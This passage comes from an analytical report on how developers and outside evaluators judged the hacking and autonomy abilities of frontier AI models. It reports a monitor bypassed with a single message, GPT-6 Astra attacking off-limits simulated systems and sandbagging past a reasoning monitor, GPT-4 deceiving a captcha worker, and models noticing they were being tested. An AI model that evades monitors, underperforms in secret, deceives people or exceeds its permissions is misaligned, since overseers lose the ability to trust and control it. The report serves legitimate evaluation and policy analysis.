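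| Automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Scored 90% on CVE-Bench | OpenAI's experts considered these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward |
| "Operationally relevant" vulnerabilities | US government testers used the model to find new bugs in real software | Experts were directing the work, and finding a bug is not the same as exploiting it |

The flag brought stronger safeguards, including automated monitoring and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest functions. AISI spent about ten hours trying to bypass the monitoring system and found a single message that could do so. Within 200 tries, the message worked on 77.8% of the forbidden requests in a set OpenAI supplied.

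OpenAI also said that its framework was ambiguous about whether every model rated High for cybersecurity needed safeguards against misbehaviour when used inside the company. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and conceded that it had no robust test of that ability. This interpretation reduced what the High rating required of OpenAI, and the company published it in its report on the first model it affected.

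### What outside testers had found

Outside testers had examined several of these models before release, but their findings appeared mostly in the developers' own reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of companies' testing, lists an assessment for OpenAI by Pattern Labs, a security firm that later changed its name to Irregular. Irregular went on to test GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's February report gives these success rates:

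| Type of challenge | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model from December, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on every type of challenge, so these results would not have shown that GPT-5.3-Codex was the model that needed a new rating. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding software and the others in a different setup. Test conditions clearly mattered, since GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 79% on network attacks in the December report.

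The American institute, CAISI, was more impressed. Its specialists used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open- and closed-source software, and the model was still producing new findings after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens. This is the strongest published evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met part of the High definition, because it concerns real software. OpenAI's summary does not give the number or severity of the bugs, or any CAISI verdict on the rating.

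Irregular also gave GPT-5.3-Codex a harder test, CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks. The model solved none of the challenges, just as Gemini 3 Pro had completed none of Google DeepMind's 13 simulated attacks. Google DeepMind treated that failure as a reason to keep its model below the CCL, but OpenAI flagged its model anyway. The different ratings may reflect which test each company used to rule out its threshold as much as differences between the models.

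### Whether AISI's trend gave earlier notice

AISI made its eight-month estimate in November 2025 and published it in December. By then, Google DeepMind's alert had been public for about six months, and OpenAI made its forecast the same month. AISI did not judge any model against a company's threshold, so it was neither ahead of nor behind the developers. It later cautioned that such trends do not show when AI will reach a particular threshold.

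The public got mostly the same warning from AISI's trend as from Google DeepMind's earlier alert. The alert was more specific, since it named a model and a level of concern. AISI added independent confirmation and a rate of progress that readers could extrapolate.

The published doubling time of eight months would have led them to expect too little progress. From a 50% time horizon of one hour in mid-2025, doubling every eight months gives just under two hours by early February 2026, and doubling every 4.7 months gives nearly three. Lyptus put GPT-5.3-Codex at roughly three hours, though on different tasks and with a slightly lower token limit. AISI's faster estimate would have been a more useful warning, but AISI reached it only in the month OpenAI raised its flag, and did not publish it until newer models had exceeded it.

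## Claude Mythos Preview: a company alarm tested by outsiders

On 7 April 2026, two months after OpenAI flagged GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic announced that it would not sell its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, mainly because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it to defend software. By mid-June, outside evaluators had confirmed that the model was much better than earlier ones at turning software flaws into working attacks. They found weaker evidence that it was also much better at finding the flaws.

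### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious *zero-days* (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously. To give defenders a head start, it provided the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in free usage.

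*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic's team searched for flaws. The team put a program's source code in an isolated container and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one, and many copies then worked on different files in parallel. Another copy checked each report and discarded the trivial ones.

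The best-known result was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. When one computer sends data to another, OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches that have not yet arrived. The model found that an attacker could send a number so far out of range that two comparisons overflowed and gave contradictory results. OpenBSD would then delete the only entry in the list, try to add another after it, and crash. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

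Readers had to take most of the claims on trust. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some reports instead. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and anyone can use it later to check that the document has not changed.

The figure of "thousands" was also partly extrapolated. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sent its contractors the bugs it considered most severe, so the same rate may not apply to the rest.

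### A restriction without a threshold

The announcement was not a flag like those in the earlier cases, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold for the model to reach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect five days before the announcement, lists four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview confirms in a footnote that the policy did not require the restriction.

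The system card also concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low", even though Anthropic decided to withhold the model. This conclusion covers only the dangers in the policy, which defines catastrophic risk as something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. For legal compliance, Anthropic uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack could reach that threshold without coming close to the policy's definition.

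Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, the day its rewritten policy took effect. Anthropic may therefore have settled the policy's wording before it knew how good the model was at hacking. But it updated the policy in early April, late April and May, and its list of changes for those updates does not mention a cyber threshold.

The company acted cautiously anyway, so the gap did no obvious harm in this case. But outsiders had no published standard to check the decision against, and Anthropic remained free to decide differently next time. OpenAI's framework would have provided such a standard. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview met the part of that framework's definition of "High" that covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

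### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

*Discovery* means finding a flaw, for example by reading a program's code and noticing that it copies incoming data into a space that is too small. To build an *exploit* for that flaw, an attacker must then work out exactly which data to send so that the program runs the attacker's commands instead of crashing. Modern systems have several defences against this, so an attacker often has to combine two or more flaws.

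Anthropic's most striking evidence was how often Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The system card describes 250 trials, which would make the success rate 72%.

The system card adds two qualifications. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which stops an attacker who controls one web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success also relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Altogether it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably.

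Mythos Preview also built exploits against fully defended systems. With no human help after the initial request, it found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take complete control of an affected server. A security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

The model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits all required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine.

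Fast exploit-writing is dangerous even if a model never finds a new flaw, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Organisations that wait weeks to install updates have been relying on this delay. Anthropic later gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits by itself.

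### AISI's tests

In AISI's own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI learned more from a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

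The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first.

AISI then received a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved later in its development, and this one solved both ranges.

| Range | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
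|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network) | Not solved | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial site) | Not solved | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. If GPT-5.5 and the newer checkpoint were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of at least three successes would still occur about a quarter of the time. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is easier to believe because it appears in both the average number of steps and the number of complete successes.

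Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network, so it did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

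The system card includes similar findings from testers whom Anthropic did not name. They also reported that the model failed to find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, brought together the public evidence. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. It adapted the method of its general index of AI capabilities, which gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and then looks for the values that best reproduce the published scores. In its basic form,

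predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The method can place two models on one scale even if they have taken different tests, as long as other models connect those tests.

The formula also shows how an easy test can make a large difference in ability look small. Suppose s is 1 and two models have abilities 2 and 4 points above a test's difficulty. They would score 88% and 98%. On a harder test, whose difficulty matches the stronger model's ability, they would score 12% and 50%.

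Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the trend since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of it each new model was. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, a model this capable would have arrived in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI gave two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received the stronger April version. Several of the tests first used to compare the models were also close to saturated, which left the April version little room to score higher.

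ExploitBench, a newer test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved full control of the V8 process with 21 of them. The only other model on the scoreboard to achieve this did so with two flaws, with the help of proprietary software.

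On ExploitGym, a university-led group's set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times within a two-hour limit, and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. The group told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch AI's results barely changed with any other ceiling of at least 50%.

Models were improving quickly on an older test, CyScenarioBench. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of its multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of its runs, according to scores that Epoch AI collected.

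Epoch AI's index relies partly on Anthropic's own test results, so it is less independent than Epoch AI itself. Epoch AI traced much of Mythos Preview's lead to four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges, and a test of financial software that Anthropic had helped develop. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all of these except AISI's ranges. ExploitBench's researchers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, which makes a serious error in those results unlikely.

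The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also overlap, so the index alone does not prove that Mythos Preview was better. But Epoch AI called Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits, which is reasonable given the large gaps on the newer tests.

### The weaker case on discovery

Epoch AI could not build a similar index for discovery because it knew of no unsaturated test of how well models find flaws in source code. It instead counted public records of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

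The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but Project Glasswing had also given defenders a very large budget. A company that searches ten times as much code will find more flaws even with an old model. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

Some evidence suggests that older models could have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw in a piece of code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it. AISLE's result would be more convincing if the small models had searched a whole operating system without raising thousands of false alarms.

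The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview reported five problems, only one of which was a real vulnerability, and a minor one. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

This is good evidence that earlier tools could find most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to discover. The result is weaker evidence of how Mythos Preview compares with earlier tools on the many programs that nobody had examined as closely.

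Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the effect of the model from that of the tools around it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared the monthly totals in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Firefox's developers fixed 25 security flaws in January, about 65 a month in February and March, when they had Opus 4.6 and new software for directing it, and 423 in April, when they had Mythos Preview. Wiblin concluded that both the software and the new model had made a large difference. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show how much more computing went into the search in April.

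Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview might be as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at it. It thought the improvement was more in accuracy. A model that can build an exploit can check that a flaw is real before reporting it, which saves time for the people who read the reports. Cloudflare, one of the companies that tried the model, also noticed that it raised few false alarms.

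### The dispute over exaggeration

Skeptics had a reasonable case in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, and OpenAI released it without any visible catastrophe. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could inspect most of the flaws. Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful model, and many of the organisations that praised it were using it for free.

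Wiblin made the best case for taking the alarm seriously, although he thought there was a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities. He argued that what the model could do mattered more than its lead over its rivals. If GPT-5.5 was just as good, two companies had this ability instead of one, and the world needed to respond more urgently. Small models that could find the same flaws would be a further reason to worry.

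He also thought that the lack of disasters proved little, because safeguards might be working, attackers might be slow to change their methods, and victims might not yet have noticed a break-in. He accepted that others could perhaps have found the OpenBSD flaw, "but they didn't!" And by publishing hashes, Anthropic had risked embarrassment if the reports behind them turned out to be weak.

These arguments support a strong response to AI hacking in general better than they support Anthropic's claim about this model. Wiblin said he didn't care how big a jump Mythos Preview was. But the size of the jump matters for judging whether a company's warnings are accurate, and whether it was right to restrict this model after selling the previous one.

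Some of the alarm went too far. Wiblin withdrew his description of Mythos Preview as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He had reasoned that the model could find serious flaws in all the main operating systems, as the best government hackers can, and could therefore break into whatever those hackers could. He later noted that very few attackers had ever broken into an up-to-date iPhone remotely, and that a model might find serious flaws without being able to link enough of them together. Carlini and colleagues had reported that problem with remote attacks on Linux.

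### What happened to the flaws

By the autumn, Anthropic was reporting flaws much faster than anyone was known to be fixing them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In early November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. VulnCheck also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of those vulnerabilities.

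Comparing the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings is misleading, because most of the findings were unconfirmed candidates that no maintainer had received. According to Anthropic's ledger, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received about 5,100 reports, some of which had skipped that review. They had fixed about 4% of what was reported to them, compared with 0.6% of all findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, pointed out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. There could be many of these, since Anthropic said in a May update that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, another partner, had more than five times as many patches as usual.

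Still, 4% is low, and maintainers had had time to act on most reports. A notice on the security site Openwall (2026) quotes the ledger from 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, and that deadline had passed for all 1,596 by early October. Even if all 217 fixes recorded by November were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 14% of them, as far as Anthropic knew. Progress had also slowed, with only 15 new fixes since VulnCheck's previous count in September.

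VulnCheck doubted Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger also listed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Duplicates can still describe real flaws, so they inflate the number of flaws more than they cast doubt on the rate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* acknowledges that the company used to count many duplicates as separate reports. If all 419 withdrawn findings were among the 6,009 that reviewers confirmed, subtracting them from the confirmed count would still leave the rate at 88%.

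There were too few people to check and repair the flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said in October that the company could not review its findings quickly enough. Its new service scans projects whose maintainers sign up, and VulnCheck objected that this leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through the service. Findings that professionals had reviewed had a much higher success rate, 94.2%, which suggests that much of that success came from their review.

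The number of fixes is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and does not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. The number is better evidence of whether Anthropic's plan to give defenders a head start worked. After seven months, defenders had made little visible use of that head start, at least in open-source software.

### How quickly outsiders confirmed the claims

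Anthropic raised the alarm publicly first, but some outsiders already had similar evidence. The unnamed testers' results appeared in the system card on 7 April, so they must have finished testing before the announcement. AISI's results on both checkpoints and the new exploit tests followed, and Epoch AI published its index 65 days after the launch. These outside results came faster than in biology, where the first large laboratory trial appeared about nine months after Anthropic flagged the risk. Testers can rerun a simulated attack in days, and a computer can check whether an exploit works.

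The outside evaluators had no threshold to judge, so none was ahead of or behind Anthropic in the sense used for the other cases. They confirmed that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits and that it could take over a small, undefended network by itself. Anthropic's claim of a similar advance in finding flaws remains unproven. The contractors' reviews make it likely that the model found thousands of real flaws, but Anthropic hired those contractors, and the published total does not show how many flaws were severe.

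AISI also had not shown that the model could successfully attack a well-defended network, the ability that matters most for attacks on banks, hospitals or power companies with competent security teams. AISI planned to add active monitoring and real-time responses to its cyber ranges, partly because undefended ranges were becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

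## GPT-6 Astra and the cryptographic findings of late 2026

Outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview left open whether an AI model could break into well-defended systems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, could. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given before, and no outside body published a view on whether Astra deserved it. Three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The American and British governments backed these findings within days, but the public could not check them.

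### From doubt to a finding

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

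A hardened system is one with extra protections and fewer ways in. One route to the lower High level requires only "reasonably hardened" targets.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra's release. OpenAI was already tightening its security, because AI agents in a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra had no part in this, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards and held back larger training runs for longer.

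OpenAI restarted one of those runs on 28 August. Four days later, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had flagged ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex because it was uncertain about them, but this was a positive finding, made 25 days after the precautionary one. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

Most customers cannot use the abilities behind the rating. At first OpenAI gave full access only to a small group of testers, including the US government, according to Fortune (2026). Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The level of access matters greatly to anyone trying to check the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of Astra complied with 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw was exploitable, while the Daybreak Blue version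 complied with 92%.

### OpenAI's evidence

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. In the spring, Mythos Preview had achieved full control with about half of the test's known flaws. OpenAI gave Astra five attempts at each flaw, and warned that the score might be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published one.

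To avoid this problem, OpenAI built a newer version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while using far fewer tokens. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks. Because it could not have memorised these flaws, finding them is better evidence of its ability than the perfect score.

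Both tests begin with known flaws, whereas the first Critical condition requires a model to find its own. OpenAI's specialists tested that more directly by having Astra attack a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, with up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but gave it no technical advice. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours, but the specialists found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

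These results fit the first condition well except for the word "many". OpenAI described two hardened products and did not say how many others had withstood Astra. In a separate test on software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws in that test were previously unknown, which suggests that Astra's ability is broad, but OpenAI does not rely on that software as a main line of defence.

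OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold is also a little looser than the definition. It describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", while the definition rules out human intervention altogether. Asking Astra to try again on the official browser would fit the summary but arguably not the definition. These are weak grounds for calling the rating wrong, since the specialists supplied no expertise, but the decision did require some judgement.

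### What outside testers examined

In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Astra's system card includes results from several outside bodies, but only Irregular, the security firm that had tested OpenAI's earlier models, measured hacking ability. SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities, while UK AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied its behaviour.

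| Tester | What it examined | Access | Published verdict on the Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Before release, on undisclosed dates | None |
| UK AISI | Conduct in simulations, and features that affect how easily people can monitor the model | Limited testing time | None |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days with a near-final version | None |
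| US government | Undisclosed, but with full access to the cyber capabilities | Early tester, and a voluntary review before release | None |

Irregular's main test asks models to break into real software and devices that have no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. Irregular's predictions of how difficult the challenges would be were not very accurate, because Astra did better on the "Hard" challenges (39%) than on the "Medium" ones (30%).

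Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These results are some evidence against the Critical rating, since both of its conditions concern hardened targets, but seven challenges are too few to show that Astra lacks the ability. A model with a one-in-four chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 13% of the time. OpenAI's specialists had also seen Astra succeed against a hardened browser, and one genuine success is enough to show that the ability exists. Neither company's results show how reliably Astra could repeat that success.

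The two companies may also use "hardened" differently. Irregular found that Astra could take control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that would normally contain such an attack. It concluded that Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", but did not relate this to OpenAI's threshold.

Irregular's other tests are more relevant to the second condition, which concerns complete attacks. Astra solved 9 of 10 multi-stage scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as OpenAI's models scored in the winter. The published evidence that Astra meets the second condition is therefore weaker, especially for targets that defenders are monitoring.

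The government institutes published much less about Astra's hacking ability than about that of earlier models. UK AISI reported on the cyber capabilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and in July it assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with CAISI. Its list of publications in late November had no similar report on Astra. One possible reason is that AISI planned to monitor models' reasoning summaries during cyber tests, but found that up to 80% of Astra's summaries were missing in long simulated attacks.

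OpenAI's system card contains no CAISI result either. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that the US government was reviewing Astra under a voluntary framework that could give officials up to 30 days' access before release. Officials may have formed a view of the Critical rating, but the card does not include one. The public record therefore contains no outside evaluator's judgment on this threshold to compare with OpenAI's.

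### How Astra behaved

UK AISI tested what Astra would do without permission, whereas the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do. In the tests, Astra was given difficult simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. All the targets were simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so UK AISI was unsure how far the result would apply to real systems.

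AISI later reported that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI, however, considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoy systems outside its assigned task 55% of the time, and Astra never did. Both findings could be correct, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another. Apollo found little deception but was not very reassured, because Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

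When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors on one set of questions. A model that did this unprompted could appear to be safely below a capability threshold. This possibility casts little doubt on the Critical rating, because a model cannot fake a working exploit.

### The cryptographic disclosure

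Encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that would take computers an impractically long time to solve. Future quantum computers may solve some of them quickly, so the US standards agency, NIST, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to these standards. After a briefing from the US, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery behind the warning was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. It saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

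On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They also said that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

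OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the algorithms or the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies would not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they were restricting access to cryptographic research.

The urgent advice is compatible with the reassurance because replacing cryptography across a large network takes years, and an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them once a practical attack exists. The companies also pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

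In most of the earlier cases, outsiders published their conclusions weeks or months after a developer raised the alarm. Here the NSA warned the public three days before the companies' statement, although the companies had already found the weaknesses and told the government. There was also no common threshold for judging the hazard. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when the company restricted Mythos Preview, and a mathematical weakness that nobody can yet exploit does not clearly meet either of OpenAI's Critical conditions.

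The three confirmations are less independent than they look, because the US government learned of the weaknesses from the companies and Britain learned of them from the US. Both governments employ expert cryptographers and would have had little reason to endorse a false alarm, so the discovery is very probably real. But the public does not know whether British experts worked through the mathematics themselves or reviewed an American summary.

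### What the public cannot check

The largest gap in what is known is the size of the weaknesses. If breaking a key should take 2^128 steps, an attacker who can perform a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A shortcut that cut the work to 2^112 steps would be a major discovery, but the attack would still take about 165 million years. With a shortcut that cut it to 2^80 steps, the attack would take two weeks. "Weakness" could describe either shortcut. The absence of an immediate threat suggests a weakness closer to the first, at least for now. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that one widely used standard remains unbroken, which narrows the possibilities only slightly.

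Outsiders also cannot tell whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, each discovery would be good evidence for the other. The joint statement leaves unclear how much of the work the models did and how much the companies' researchers did, which matters more for judging AI capability than for deciding whether to replace an algorithm.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how researchers using Mythos Preview had found attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

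A post on a cryptography blog, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK result was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to verify because it was a subtle gain in speed. A computer-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

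The December findings may describe an attack that already works on small keys, or one that only reduces an impossible amount of work to a smaller but still impossible amount. In the first case, the companies could demonstrate the attack without revealing the method by breaking keys that outsiders had chosen. In the second, there would be nothing to demonstrate, and outsiders would need to see the mathematics to check the claim.

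## Autonomous work and the review of Claude Opus 4.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, tested whether the model could operate on its own, because it was worried about models that could earn money, copy themselves to new computers and avoid being shut down. ARC Evals let early versions of GPT-4 run code and delegate work to copies of themselves. The model completed some steps, and in one exercise it got a freelance worker to solve a captcha by pretending to have poor eyesight, but it was ineffective at the task as a whole. ARC Evals could not fine-tune the model and did not test the final version, so a more thorough attempt might have got further.

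By 2026, the main question about autonomy was whether a model could do an AI company's own research. If it could, progress might speed up so much that every other dangerous capability arrived sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of this. Three months later, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic had shown that it was.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

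METR's main evidence on autonomy is the time horizon, which it estimates much as AISI does for hacking. Its 228 tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals in these fields to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

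A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives for the curve is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

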